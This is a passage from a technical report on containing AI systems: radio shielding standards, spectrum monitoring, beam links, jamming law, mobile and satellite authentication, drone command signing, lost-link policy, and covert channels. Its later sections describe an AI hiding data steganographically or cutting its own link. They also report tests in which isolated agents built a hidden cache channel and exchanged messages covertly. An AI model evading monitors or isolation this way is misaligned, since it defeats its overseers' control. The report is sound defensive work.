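Two US documents are the usual references for rooms of this kind. ICD 705 and its technical specifications cover the construction of SCIFs (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities), where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence. NSA 94-106 is a performance standard for shielding. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, builders often treat the two as interchangeable, although ICD 705 sets no shielding level and a room built to it will not meet NSA 94-106, which requires up to 100 dB of shielding at 10 GHz.

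ICD 705 requires a foil layer only where an official decides the room needs one. The foil goes between two layers of wallboard and continues a few inches onto the floor and ceiling. Builders attach the outer wallboard with screws that go through the foil. NSA 94-106 requires metal on all six sides of the room, shielded doors, filters on the cables and treatment of every pipe and duct.

A second article, In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, compares measurements from two finished or nearly finished rooms. One followed NSA 94-106, and the other had ICD 705 walls plus shielded doors, filters, and a shielded floor and ceiling. The second room's shielding was at least 55 dB weaker on average and up to 80 dB weaker at some points. If the better room achieved 100 dB, the other would average about 45 dB, which is too little for the 54 dB example. The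 comparison covers only two rooms, and the walls don't explain the whole gap because the weaker room also had windows and a target of only 10 to 30 dB.

The article also describes mistakes that a company building its first shielded room could easily repeat. Some builders filter every power line but leave data cables unfiltered because they come up through the floor. Plumbers and air-conditioning contractors hang equipment from rods that pierce the ceiling shield hundreds of times. No door on the market combines the soundproofing that a SCIF needs with 100 dB of shielding, and modifying a high-security lock to fit a shielded door voids its security rating. The builder therefore has to install one door for sound and security and another for radio shielding, and most plans don't leave space for both.

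### How engineers measure a shield

An engineer measures a wall's attenuation by recording how much of a test signal reaches a receiver with nothing between the two antennas, then repeating the measurement with the wall between them. The attenuation is the difference between the two readings in decibels.

NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (NSA 94-106, 1994) describes how to test the shielding. For magnetic and electric fields, which matter at low frequencies, the antennas face each other on opposite sides of the wall, separated by 61 cm plus the wall's thickness. For radio waves from 100 MHz to 10 GHz, the transmitter stands at least 6 m from the wall where there is room, and the receiver is close to the wall on the other side. Engineers turn the antennas until the signal is strongest. They test all around the door frame and at ducts, filters and accessible joints, and they test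 the walls, floor and ceiling at least once for every 17 square metres. If possible, they put the transmitter inside and the receiver outside, because a real leak would travel in that direction.

The lowest result counts as the attenuation of the whole room, because an outsider can look for the weakest spot and an average would hide it.

The specification also requires power filters to weaken signals by at least 100 dB from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, and to run at full load for ten hours before they are tested. The contractor guarantees the shielding for five years. Building work can damage it in that time, for example if an electrician drills through a wall to add a cable, so the operator should test again after any building work and check the door more often. A US Navy specification for welded rooms, NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), lists separate tests for welds,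 leaking seams and attenuation, followed by a final test in service.

A room can pass its shielding tests and still leak at an untested frequency. NSA 94-106 requires radio-wave tests at only four frequencies: 100 MHz, 400 MHz, 1 GHz and 10 GHz. None of these is a common Wi-Fi frequency, and some newer radio equipment works at 60 GHz, where the honeycomb cells of an ordinary air vent may be too wide to block the signal. The specification lets the buyer, the US government, demand tests at other frequencies. A company should include the same right in its contract.

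Some older standards are cheaper to meet. Interference Technology's *RFI Shielding Principles* (2015) lists NSA 73-2A, a standard for foil rooms that requires 50 dB of shielding from 10 MHz to 1 GHz. Even if such a room also provided 50 dB at 2.4 GHz, it would fall 4 dB short of what the example requires, before any margin.

### Computers that transmit by accident

A computer without a radio still emits radio waves, because the currents in its chips and cables change millions or billions of times per second. Some of these emissions, called emanations, depend on the data the machine is processing. Software could deliberately vary them to create a covert channel.

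Ordinary product rules limit emissions to prevent interference with radios and televisions, not to protect secrets. At 500 MHz, US rules allow home computers to produce a field of 200 microvolts per metre at a distance of 3 m. The ITU relates field strength e to distance d and transmitted power p by e = √(30p)/d, which gives a power of 12 billionths of a watt, or −49 dBm. This is 69 dB weaker than the Wi-Fi transmitter. That power alone may be too weak for an outsider to use at 100 m, but the arithmetic for slow signals also applies here, and a receiver in the next room is much closer.

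TEMPEST is the US government's name for its work on emanations, including standards that limit them. Wireless devices can pick up a nearby computer's emanations and transmit them, so a US military rule, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Unclassified wireless devices must not be allowed* (2016), keeps such devices out of SCIFs unless officials approve them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that current data centre standards seldom recommend sufficient controls on emanations except for classified work.

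### What the SL5 draft requires

The draft divides a site into Red Zones, where protected information may be present, and Black Zones, which have no network path to that information. Every machine and office on the isolated network must be in a Red Zone. Red Zones follow some of the ICD 705 rules and add TEMPEST protection. This protection includes radio shielding and separately conditioned power, which prevents anyone from learning what the machines are doing from the power line.

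Besides wireless devices, the draft bans cameras, microphones, video-conferencing equipment and windows from Red Zones. If a safety code requires a window, the window must not open and must block radio and light.

For the machines that process the most sensitive models, Thiergart and colleagues add racks that meet NSA 94-106. A rack is easier to shield well than a whole building because it is small and nobody has to walk through its door. The racks also help make up for a weakness in the rules for the room. Under the draft, the room's shielding is supposed to prevent signals from leaving a Red Zone, but judging by In Compliance Magazine's measurements, ICD 705 walls alone may only reduce them moderately. The racks would supply most of the missing attenuation, but only for the equipment inside them. A radio in an office computer elsewhere in the Red Zone would be shielded only by the room.

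The drafters haven't decided whether the racks need the full NSA 94-106 attenuation or a reduced level. The choice is hard because AI accelerators need a great deal of cooling and power, and every pipe and cable is another place where signals can leak. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its rooms, and the drafters question whether this gives enough assurance. For shielding, at least, an outside laboratory could repeat the measurements.

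### What people carry in

Removing every radio from the equipment achieves little if an engineer walks in with a phone. The simplest rule is that staff leave all electronics in lockers outside the shielded area, with a metal detector or a search at the door. They forget about watches, earphones, fitness bands and car keys more often than phones, so the rule should list these items.

A phone is a risk even without a signal, because it can photograph a screen and its owner can carry the photograph out. The Urban Institute, a US research organisation, made this point about phones prisoners use in jammed buildings, according to WVTF's *FCC votes to allow contraband cell phone jamming at state prisons* (2026). Staff therefore need to be checked when they leave as well as when they enter.

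Medical devices are a difficult exception because many hearing aids, insulin pumps and pacemakers contain radios that the wearer can't remove and the employer has no right to modify. Bastille (2025), a company that sells radio monitoring equipment, lists the measures that secure facilities use for approved devices: registration, escorts, inspections and continuous monitoring. Bastille has an interest in recommending continuous monitoring, but the measure is reasonable because once the monitor has recorded a hearing aid's normal signal, staff can investigate if it changes.

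A room that blocks radio signals also blocks firefighters' radios and emergency calls from mobile phones, so it needs a wired telephone and alarm. Fire codes in many US cities require emergency radios to work indoors, so the operator may have to agree on an exception with the fire service before construction starts.

### Monitoring the spectrum

A spectrum monitor is a receiver that measures signal strength across many frequencies. Staff first record the site's normal signal levels. They then look for changes, such as a cellular signal in a room with no phones, and compare its strength at several receivers to find the source.

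A monitor works best inside the shield. If the same transmitter is in a room with 100 dB of shielding, the outsider's signal loses 80 dB to distance and 100 dB to the shield, and the dish recovers 24 dB. The signal loses only 54 dB on its way to a monitor 5 m from the transmitter, so the monitor receives it about 102 dB stronger than the outsider does. To deliver even one bit per second to the outsider, the transmitter would need a power of at least −20 dBm. The monitor would then receive −74 dBm, as strong as many household Wi-Fi signals, in a room that should have almost no radio signals. A shield and a monitor therefore work much better together than separately, because the shield forces a transmitter to use more power and keeps out neighbours' signals that would otherwise set off false alarms.

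The calculation assumes that the monitor covers the right frequency at the right time. A scanning receiver that covers 100 MHz at once needs 60 steps to scan 6 GHz, so it listens to any one frequency less than 2% of the time and can miss a short burst. Several receivers, or one that covers more frequencies at once, reduce this gap but cost more. The advantage also shrinks if the transmitter is next to a hole in the shield. A monitor only raises an alarm, so someone has to be on duty to search the room. A key could be sent through a 100 dB shield in a fraction of a second, before a guard could arrive.

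### Microwave and laser beams

The transmitter considered so far sends power in all directions. A directional antenna concentrates that power in a beam, which increases the range and leaves less for a monitor outside the beam to detect. The width of a dish's beam in degrees is roughly 70 times the wavelength divided by the dish's diameter. At 60 GHz the wavelength is 5 mm, so a dish 30 cm across has a beam about 1.2 degrees wide. At 1 km the beam is 20 m across.

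Such a dish has a gain of about 43 dBi, so a pair at either end of a 1 km link adds 86 dB. Distance removes 128 dB, and oxygen in the air, which absorbs this frequency unusually well, removes about 15 dB more. A weak 10 dBm transmitter would still deliver −47 dBm, enough for a fast connection.

Suppose a monitor with a simple antenna is 100 m to one side. Outside its main beam, a good dish may send only a tenth of the power that an antenna radiating equally in all directions would, so the monitor receives about −108 dBm. If the signal is 1 GHz wide, the noise across that bandwidth is −84 dBm, which is 24 dB stronger than the signal. A specialised receiver might still detect the signal, but an ordinary monitor probably would not.

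A laser beam is narrower still. With a divergence of 1 milliradian, it widens by about 1 m per kilometre. A radio monitor can't detect its light, and a camera outside the beam can detect only the light that dust, rain or fog scatters towards it.

Both kinds of beam need a clear path. An ordinary brick wall stops a laser completely, and metal or thick concrete stops most of a 60 GHz signal, but plain glass lets some of both through. The receiver could be almost anywhere in view. From a roof 20 m high, the horizon is about 16 km away, and in a city that view may include thousands of windows. Nobody can inspect them all, so the operator has to control the places on the site from which a beam could start.

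A survey for laser links can follow the same order as the radio survey. Staff mark every window, roof, balcony and large vent on a plan, and note which rooms and machines have a view out through each. They keep protected equipment in rooms without windows. If a window has to stay, permanent opaque panels are better than blinds, which anyone can raise. Shielded glass may not block a laser, even if it reduces radio signals at 10 GHz by 40 to 80 dB, the range that In Compliance Magazine gives. An indicator light that flickers with a server's activity can also carry information if someone can see it from outside.

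The roof needs a lock and a record of who goes up. Staff can photograph it every month and compare the pictures to spot any new box or dish. They should also open existing equipment that has a line of sight off the site, such as security cameras and mobile phone antennas that the landlord let another company install.

Some companies deliberately use beams to connect two buildings without digging up a road. The narrow beam provides some privacy, but the spot at the far end is usually much larger than the receiver. A 10 cm lens in a spot 1 m across collects 1% of the light, and someone nearby could collect part of the rest. The link therefore needs encryption and mutual authentication like any other. The SL5 draft would not allow such a link for traffic leaving a Red Zone from an enclave, because it requires that traffic to run through hardened conduit with alarms even if it is encrypted.

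### Why a company cannot simply jam the signals

A jammer transmits noise on a signal's frequency so that receivers can't make out the signal. Jammers are illegal for companies in most circumstances, though they seem like a cheap alternative to a shield.

US federal law prohibits operating, selling or marketing jammers, partly because they can block emergency calls. Guidance from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2020), the US radio regulator, allows no exemption for use inside a business and warns of large fines, seizure of the equipment and prison.

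On 19 November 2026, the FCC made an exception for state prisons and local jails, allowing them to jam contraband phones. The order creates a new category of unauthorised signals that includes those from contraband phones, according to Neenan (2026), in *FCC Unanimously Approves Prison Jamming Order*. One commissioner, Anna Gomez, dissented in part because of the risk of unintended disruption. Prisons must test repeatedly that phones outside still work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC gives state prisons the go-ahead to jam signals from contraband cellphones* (2026).

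A data centre can't use this exception. The FCC (2025) announced that the proposal behind the order aimed to limit jammers to correctional facilities, and its chairman, Brendan Carr, said in November that the agency was not considering jamming anywhere else. Evidence from prisons also suggests that jamming would be a poor choice even if it were legal. The Urban Institute estimated the cost at $1.5 million to $2.5 million per facility. TIA (2025), a telecommunications trade association with an interest in opposing jammers, cited a federal test in which the risk of harmful interference extended to at least 40 m from the jammer. The testers did not determine how much farther it went.

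Jamming also works poorly against a hidden transmitter that only sends data. A prisoner's phone has to receive signals from the network before it can make a call, so noise inside the prison is enough to stop it. Because the hidden transmitter doesn't need to receive anything, a jammer would have to overwhelm the outsider's receiver, somewhere beyond the fence, along with every other receiver in the area. A shield works against both devices, and it doesn't interfere with anyone because it transmits nothing.

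British law is similar. Deliberate interference without authority can lead to two years in prison and an unlimited fine, according to *Rules on using radio equipment* (2023) from Ofcom, the UK regulator. Ofcom doesn't license jammers, although other laws allow them in special cases such as prisons. It sometimes licenses interference tests in places remote or shielded enough to protect others. According to heise online's *Radio silence*, the UK government has planned rules against possessing certain devices for car theft, and in 2026 it began consulting on extending them to all types of jammer.

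The law can restrict monitoring too. In the UK, it is an offence to use radio equipment without authority to find out the contents, sender or addressee of a message meant for someone else. A monitor near a public street will pick up signals from strangers' phones and the neighbours' Wi-Fi. The operator should therefore set it to record frequency, strength, time and direction, and get legal advice before anyone tries to decode a signal or identify its sender.

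## Controlling systems that need a wireless link

A delivery robot, a car or a drone can't work inside a shielded room, and the operator couldn't supervise it without a radio. A phone usually has cellular, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and other short-range radios, often several on one chip. For machines like these, the operator has to keep the number of wireless links small, control what they connect to, and decide in advance what the machine does when they fail.

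### Restricting a radio that has to stay

Suppose a company has 200 delivery robots on city pavements, each with an AI system that plans routes and talks to customers. The company can give each robot a single approved modem and remove the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chips. It can also run a firewall on a small separate computer between the modem and the AI system's computer, so that an intruder who takes over the AI system's computer doesn't also control the firewall. A cellular modem can carry calls and text messages as well as data, and the company should turn off any of these channels it doesn't need.

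In a warehouse, port or mine, the company can run a private mobile network with its own base stations, and the robots' traffic never has to cross the internet. *6.1 Primary authentication and key agreement*, part of the 5G standard from the mobile standards body 3GPP, allows a private network to use a different login method from public networks, so the company could use certificates like those on its servers. A private network covers only the site, and the company has to configure the modems so that they can't join a public network.

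On public streets, the robots can use an ordinary carrier and send all traffic through a mutually authenticated, encrypted tunnel to the company's own gateway. The gateway rejects any machine without a valid certificate and applies the egress policy to traffic from the others. Ericsson's *Designing 6G security* describes a similar arrangement in which critical services can add their own credentials and protection on top of a shared network.

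The tunnel restricts a robot only if the robot can't send anything outside the tunnel. The robot's firewall can enforce this, and the carrier can enforce it independently by letting the robots' SIMs reach only the gateway's address. The carrier can also block calls and texts, refuse service abroad and cap data use. An AI system with full control of the robot can't change these rules, because they run on the carrier's equipment. But they apply only to the company's SIMs, so they don't cover a second SIM or a Wi-Fi chip that the technicians missed. In many countries, a phone can also make emergency calls without a SIM.

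The tunnel and the carrier's rules work best together for the delivery robots, because if there is a mistake in one, the other still applies. An AI assistant on an employee's phone is harder to restrict, because the employee needs the radios for other things. The company can have the phone's operating system send work apps' traffic through the tunnel and block that traffic when the tunnel is down, but other apps can still use the radios.

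### How a SIM and a mobile network identify each other

A SIM is a small chip that holds a subscriber's identity and a secret key k, which only the SIM and the subscriber's home network know. Khan and Mitchell (2016), in *Retrofitting mutual authentication to GSM using RAND hijacking*, describe the login in GSM, a second-generation (2G) system from the early 1990s:

1. The phone sends its identity to the network it has reached, which may be a foreign one.
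2. That network asks the subscriber's home network for login data.
3. The home network picks a random 128-bit challenge N. It computes the expected answer and a temporary encryption key from N and k, then sends all three to the visited network.
4. The visited network sends N to the phone, which passes it to the SIM.
5. The SIM computes the answer and the encryption key. The phone keeps the encryption key and returns the answer.
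6. The visited network compares the phone's answer with the expected one. If they match, it provides service.

The visited network can therefore authenticate a subscriber without ever learning k.

GSM has no step in which the phone verifies the network. A document submitted to 3GPP explains that the designers were concerned about service fraud, such as making calls at someone else's expense, which can be prevented by having only the phone prove its identity. According to *Security in the GSM network*, building a base station was also too expensive at the time for an attack to be worthwhile. That changed as the equipment became cheaper. A false base station can accept any answer to the challenge it sends the phone and, because the network decides whether to use encryption, can leave encryption off.

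Third-generation (3G) networks fixed this by sending a token with the challenge. The token contains a sequence number and a message authentication code, which the home network computes from k, the challenge and the sequence number. The SIM answers only if the code is correct and the sequence number is new, so a false base station can't forge a token or reuse an old one. If the phone sent a nonce instead, the visited network would have to contact the home network during every login. With a sequence number, the home network can prepare several logins in advance.

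5G keeps this exchange but gives the home network more control. Under 3GPP's *TS 33.501* (2026), the visited network gets only a hash of the expected answer. That network hashes the phone's answer, compares the two hashes and forwards the answer to the home network, which does its own check. A dishonest visited network therefore can't fake proof that a subscriber has logged in. The phone also encrypts its permanent identity so that only the home network can recover it, according to *5G AKA draft vulnerability*, an analysis of the protocol.

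A successful login shows that the SIM is present, but not which machine it is in. If a thief moves a robot's SIM to a laptop, the network will authenticate the laptop. The company can solder the SIM to the robot's circuit board and ask the carrier to accept it only with that modem's hardware number, although an attacker may be able to copy the number. The tunnel provides a stronger check if its private key is stored in a separate security chip. The tunnel also authenticates the company's gateway, which the SIM login doesn't do.

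### False base stations after 2G

Even in 5G, mutual authentication starts only after the phone has chosen a base station. The phone chooses using settings that nearby stations broadcast, and Song, Reiter and Kwon (2026) point out in *TESLA-for-5G* that it can't verify who sent them. A false station with a strong signal can therefore attract phones and interrupt their service or move them to 2G, even though it can't complete the 5G login. Jacobs reports in *Criminals are driving fake cell towers through cities* that criminals use portable stations to attract phones over 4G, move them to 2G and send them fraudulent texts, sometimes in less than ten seconds.

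In July 2026, a Hungarian carrier noticed faults that kept changing location and had no ordinary technical cause. *Egy kínai férfi mozgó autóból küldözhetett adathalász sms-eket Magyarországon* (444, 2026) reports that over ten days the carrier recorded 88,235 network events connected with a false base station, some of them from the same phones. Radio measurements showed that the station was in a moving car, which police followed across the country before arresting the driver. *Unprecedented SMS Blaster Arrests* (Fanfair, 2026) reports that in a similar case in Toronto, police identified more than 13 million times when phones could not connect properly to genuine stations. The police warned that these interruptions could also have blocked emergency calls.

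The robot company should turn off 2G or buy modems without it. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Disable 2G*, Android phones can disable 2G in the radio hardware, which stops them from even scanning for 2G networks. The robots should also never treat a text message as a command, because texts from a false base station bypass the carrier's filters.

Carriers can use the signal reports that phones send them to look for false stations. 3GPP's *E.2 Examples of using measurement reports* explains that a station with the wrong identifier or frequency will not match the carrier's records. A false station that copies a real one's settings is harder to detect.

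A more complete solution is to authenticate the broadcasts. Song and colleagues propose doing this with TESLA, a method in which the sender reveals each key shortly after using it. In their test on open-source 5G software, a phone took about 109 milliseconds to select a station it already knew. No mobile standard includes such protection yet. 3GPP's *System Information protection and base station authenticity/paging protection* (2026) is a draft proposal to investigate, as part of the study of 6G security, whether and how to protect broadcasts. Its list of requirements is still blank.

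### Signed commands for drones

Many small drones exchange messages with their ground stations in a format called MAVLink. Its second version can add 13 bytes to each message: one for the number of the link, six for a timestamp and six for a signature. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* defines the signature as

first 48 bits of H(key, header, contents, checksum, link number, timestamp)

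where H is a common hash function, SHA-256. The signature therefore covers the whole message, and changing an altitude from 50 m to 500 m would make it invalid. An attacker who sent 1,000 random signatures per second would need about 8,900 years on average to find a valid one.

A MAVLink signature is actually a message authentication code, because the drone and the ground station share the key. Each drone should therefore have its own key, as each pair of servers would. The key should be randomly generated, because the keys that MAVLink can derive from a typed password are easier to guess.

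The timestamp counts units of 10 microseconds since the start of 2015 and increases with every message. The drone rejects a message if its timestamp is older than the last one from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind the drone's own clock. If someone records an order to land and resends it five minutes later, it fails both tests. An attacker can still delay an order by up to about a minute if no newer message arrives first. MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)* explains that the drone also has to keep one record of timestamps for all its links, to stop messages recorded on one link from working on another.

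This protection can be weaker after a restart, when the drone relies on a stored time. PX4, a widely used autopilot program, saves the time when someone installs the key and when the drone shuts down normally, according to its *MAVLink Message Signing*. But most people turn off a drone by pulling out its battery, so it usually restarts with the time the key was installed. Old messages may then look recent until the drone gets the correct time. MAVLink recommends saving the time at least once a minute, and an operator could also make the drone refuse radio commands until its clock is correct.

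The PX4 autopilot leaves message signing off by default. Even with signing on, it accepts three kinds of unsigned message (radio status, reports of nearby aircraft and collision warnings) because some of the equipment that sends them can't sign. Anyone in range could forge a collision warning, so the autopilot shouldn't make a dangerous manoeuvre in response to one alone. PX4 accepts new keys only over a USB cable, so an attacker can't replace the key by radio. But someone with physical access to the drone can disable signing by removing the memory card that holds the key.

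Signing a message doesn't encrypt it, so an eavesdropper can still read the drone's position and orders. To keep these secret, the operator needs an encrypted radio or an encrypted tunnel.

A signature also doesn't limit which commands the sender can give. If an AI system on the drone plans the flight, its computer may hold a valid key and send correctly signed commands to fly over an airport. The operator should therefore set limits in the autopilot, such as a permitted area and a maximum height, and block any message from the AI system that would change them.

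### Satellite terminals and remote shut-offs

A satellite terminal typically has its own identity and secret key, and the network authenticates it before providing service. According to Ericsson, satellite-based mobile networks use the same security principles as networks on the ground. Companies that make their own terminals, such as SpaceX with its Starlink service, can use their own protocols.

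Starlink can disable a single terminal by its ID number, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *SpaceX Disables 2,500 Starlink Terminals Allegedly Used By Asian Scam Centers*. A satellite company can also restrict service by area, because it has to know roughly where a terminal is to point a beam at it. A beam can be many kilometres wide, so restricting service near a border may cut off legitimate users or miss some terminals. A position reported by the terminal is more precise, but only as reliable as the terminal's navigation receiver and software.

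In October 2025, SpaceX announced that it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar, where Starlink has no licence. The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds* notes that it was unclear when the terminals went offline. The remote shut-off affected more than 80 times as many terminals as the 30 that soldiers had seized that week.

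The cutoff came late, however. Starlink had been Myanmar's top-ranked internet provider every day from 3 July to 1 October, according to *SpaceX cuts off 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centers*, an AFP report in Tuoi Tre News. Disabling a known terminal is probably quick, but the company first has to identify the terminal and decide to act.

The shut-off may also have been incomplete. In November, the US Department of Justice issued seizure warrants that named terminals in scam compounds and indicated that SpaceX should disable them, according to Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?*. Some of these terminals may have been active after the October announcement, although the warrants don't prove it. Without a reliable count of the terminals near the compounds, nobody outside SpaceX can calculate what share it disabled.

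An operator of AI systems shouldn't rely on a satellite company as its only emergency stop, because the company can't disable another provider's terminals and may cut off the operator's own machines by mistake. The operator can still keep a list of its terminals' ID numbers, agree on a maximum response time with the company and practise the shut-off with one terminal.

### Phones that connect directly to satellites

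Satellite internet used to require a dish or a special handset, which staff could look for. Some ordinary phones can now exchange messages with satellites, and some carriers offer satellite service through a phone's normal cellular radio. 3GPP's study of 6G assumes built-in support for both ground and satellite networks, so satellite connectivity may become a standard phone feature (3GPP, 2026).

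The list of links therefore has to include the satellite services that each cellular modem can use, even if nobody has bought a satellite terminal. A phone at a remote mine may now have a link even if the coverage map shows no base stations nearby. The operator also has to check whether the carrier's restrictions apply when a robot connects through a satellite partner. If the carrier normally lets a SIM reach only the company's gateway, staff should repeat the test over the satellite connection or have the carrier turn satellite service off. Inside a building, shielding the roof against radio signals matters as much as shielding the walls.

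### Satellite navigation

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its position, and a receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. The receiver needs four satellites to work out its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. Because receivers don't transmit, a satellite can serve any number of them, but a receiver can't authenticate a satellite by sending it a challenge.

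Someone nearby can spoof the receiver by broadcasting false signals that give it a wrong position or time. The European Commission (2025) reports that some users experience errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, particularly around the Baltic and Black Seas and in parts of the Middle East. A spoofed drone might fly out of its permitted area while its autopilot calculates that it is still inside.

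Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have offered a free service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Signing every message would take too much space. OSNMA has only 600 bits per satellite every 30 seconds, and one common elliptic-curve signature would take up 512 of them. Galileo therefore uses TESLA, the method that Song and colleagues propose for 5G:

1. The sender picks a random key Kₙ and repeatedly applies a one-way function F to get Kₙ₋₁ = F(Kₙ), and so on down to K₀. Anyone can calculate earlier keys in this chain from later ones, but not the reverse.
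2. The sender signs K₀ with a digital signature, which the receiver checks with a public key.
3. In each time interval i, the sender uses a secret key derived from Kᵢ to compute message authentication codes, and the receiver stores the messages and codes.
4. The sender later reveals Kᵢ. The receiver applies F to it i times, checks that the result is K₀, and then checks the stored codes.

The receiver stops accepting messages for an interval before a forger can learn that interval's key, Kᵢ. This works only if the receiver already knows the approximate time, since a receiver whose clock is too far behind would accept forged messages. OSNMA needs a trusted time source accurate to within five minutes to start, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection*. The receiver doesn't have to store any secrets,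 so taking one apart doesn't let anyone forge signals.

OSNMA authenticates the data in the signal but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate distance. A delay of one microsecond adds 300 m to the measured distance without changing the data. Unpredictable codes make the signals harder, but not impossible, to replay. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) limits the service to uses that don't affect human safety, unless the user adds other approved systems. A car or drone should therefore compare its satellite position with other measurements, such as wheel rotation, acceleration and camera images.

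Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service will address the timing problem by encrypting one of the ranging signals. Users will download encrypted sections of the signal's code in advance, decrypt them with keys that OSNMA reveals later, and compare them with the signal they received. Testing on satellites began in December 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*. The service will make spoofing harder, but the downloads require an internet link, and the operator has to add that link to the list.

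Adoption of OSNMA is growing. New trucks and buses in the EU have had to carry a tachograph (a device that records driving time) with OSNMA since December 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). The vehicle's navigation system may not use OSNMA, though.

### When the link is lost

Authentication lets a machine reject false commands, but a jammer can still block genuine ones by drowning out the signal, which requires no key. A draft submitted to 3GPP for the 6G study describes radio as inherently susceptible to jamming, and Song and colleagues exclude jamming from the attacks their protocol is meant to prevent. Adding a second link on another frequency, such as satellite service as a backup for cellular, helps but creates another channel to restrict. Tunnels, bad weather or a broken antenna can still leave the machine with no link.

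| Response to a lost link | Where it works well | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A slow robot on a pavement | A car may stop in a traffic lane, and a hovering drone will run out of power |
| Return | A drone with a clear route and enough battery | Jamming or spoofing may also affect navigation, and the route may have become unsafe |
| Continue | A car that has to leave a tunnel or a junction | Nobody can correct or stop the machine |

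Stopping is the safest default for a machine that can stop without endangering anyone, although a jammer can then halt a whole fleet. A drone needs enough reserve power to return home. If it is 6 km away and flies at 15 m/s, the trip takes 400 seconds in still air, but 600 seconds against a 5 m/s headwind. If its position estimate is unreliable, landing nearby may be safer than returning.

When an AI system that needs supervision loses its wireless link, continuing to operate is the riskiest choice. An attacker could jam the link to block a stop order, or the AI system could cut it if it controlled the modem. Losing the link should never give the system more freedom. A car might continue for 30 seconds at reduced speed, only along its approved route, to reach a safe place to stop. Its permission to drive would then expire unless a new one arrived, as with a cluster that needs regular signed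 permission to run.

The time limit for a lost link should depend on where the vehicle is. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 28 m in two seconds, so a two-second limit may be reasonable on a busy street, but it would cause needless stops wherever reception is poor. Conventional software on a separate computer should measure how long the link has been lost and carry out the response, with direct control of the brakes or the autopilot. The AI system can suggest a safe place to stop, but it should not be able to extend the limit.

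## Limiting how much information can leak

A link can leak information even if the operator has approved it and both endpoints have authenticated each other. An agent allowed to send only test reports to its operator could hide part of a customer's file in the wording of a report. Two agents with no link between them could also signal to each other through a server they both use. Allowlists and certificates don't prevent either leak, because the report goes to an approved destination and the two agents never connect directly. Operators can rarely close every such path, so they also try to limit how much information each one can carry.

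### Hidden content and shared machines

Steganography means hiding one message inside another that looks ordinary. It is possible because there is usually more than one acceptable way to write something. If a program picks one of four equally suitable phrases, its choice can stand for two bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The upper limit is the text's entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable the text is:

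H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible text. A choice among four equally likely phrases has an entropy of 2 bits, and a text the recipient could have predicted completely has none. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing schemes for hiding data in a language model's response can hide almost as many bits as the response's entropy. Filters that look for long strings of numbers or improbable wording catch only crude attempts.

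Programs that share a machine or a service also affect each other, for instance by slowing each other down. If one program can cause such an effect and another can measure it, they have a covert channel. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US government, distinguishes storage channels from timing channels. In a storage channel, the sender changes something that the receiver later reads, such as the amount on Lampson's bill. In a timing channel, the sender conveys information through when something happens. Either kind is noisy if other programs also affect what the receiver observes. A sender can combine several slow channels into a faster one.

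Covert channels can carry information inward too. Gligor imagines an accounts program containing malicious code that takes hidden input from an unauthorised user and prints cheques for that user. An agent could receive orders the same way, bypassing the verifier that checks signed orders.

In tests that OpenAI described in October 2026, agents in separate sandboxes communicated through the hardware they shared. Most of the channels were slow, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026), but in 2017 researchers demonstrated a channel between two rented cloud machines that was fast enough for a remote login session. Such a channel needs a cooperating program at each end, and the information gets outside only if the receiving program has an external connection.

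Shared software can carry much more information than shared hardware. Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the July incident at OpenAI, reported that about 1,200 agents the company meant to isolate from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal service.

### Measuring a channel in bits per second

A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry information with as few errors as its users want. If the sender can choose among M signals that the receiver can always tell apart, and each signal takes t seconds, the capacity is

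C = log₂(M)/t bits per second

A sender that produces ten signals per second, each either high or low, can therefore send 10 bits per second. Noise reduces this. If a fraction p of the signals arrive wrong, the capacity falls to

C = [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]/t

With 11% of the signals wrong, the capacity is about 5 bits per second, because the sender has to add repetition for the receiver to correct the errors. With 40% wrong, it is about 0.3 bits per second. It reaches zero only at 50%, when random guessing would be just as accurate as reading the signals.

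NIST's catalogue of security controls includes covert channel analysis, in which developers look for possible storage and timing channels and estimate the maximum capacity of each. Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* lists optional additions, such as testing which channels an attacker could exploit and reducing their capacity to a chosen limit. But the control is not in NIST's low, moderate or high baseline, according to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, so a company can meet even the high baseline without looking for covert channels.

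An estimate of capacity covers only the channels that someone has found. Gligor lists the system's configuration among the factors that affect capacity, so the operator should repeat the measurement after changing the hardware or the operating system.

### What the defences cost

Running two programs on separate machines removes every channel that depends on a shared processor or shared memory, but it is expensive. If each sandbox uses a fifth of a server on average, giving every sandbox its own server requires five times as many servers. A cheaper arrangement groups sandboxes by what they can access, with those that can read customer records on one set of machines and those that can connect to the internet on another. Sandboxes in the same group may still be able to signal to each other, but a sandbox with customer records can't use a shared processor or memory to pass them to one with an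 internet connection.

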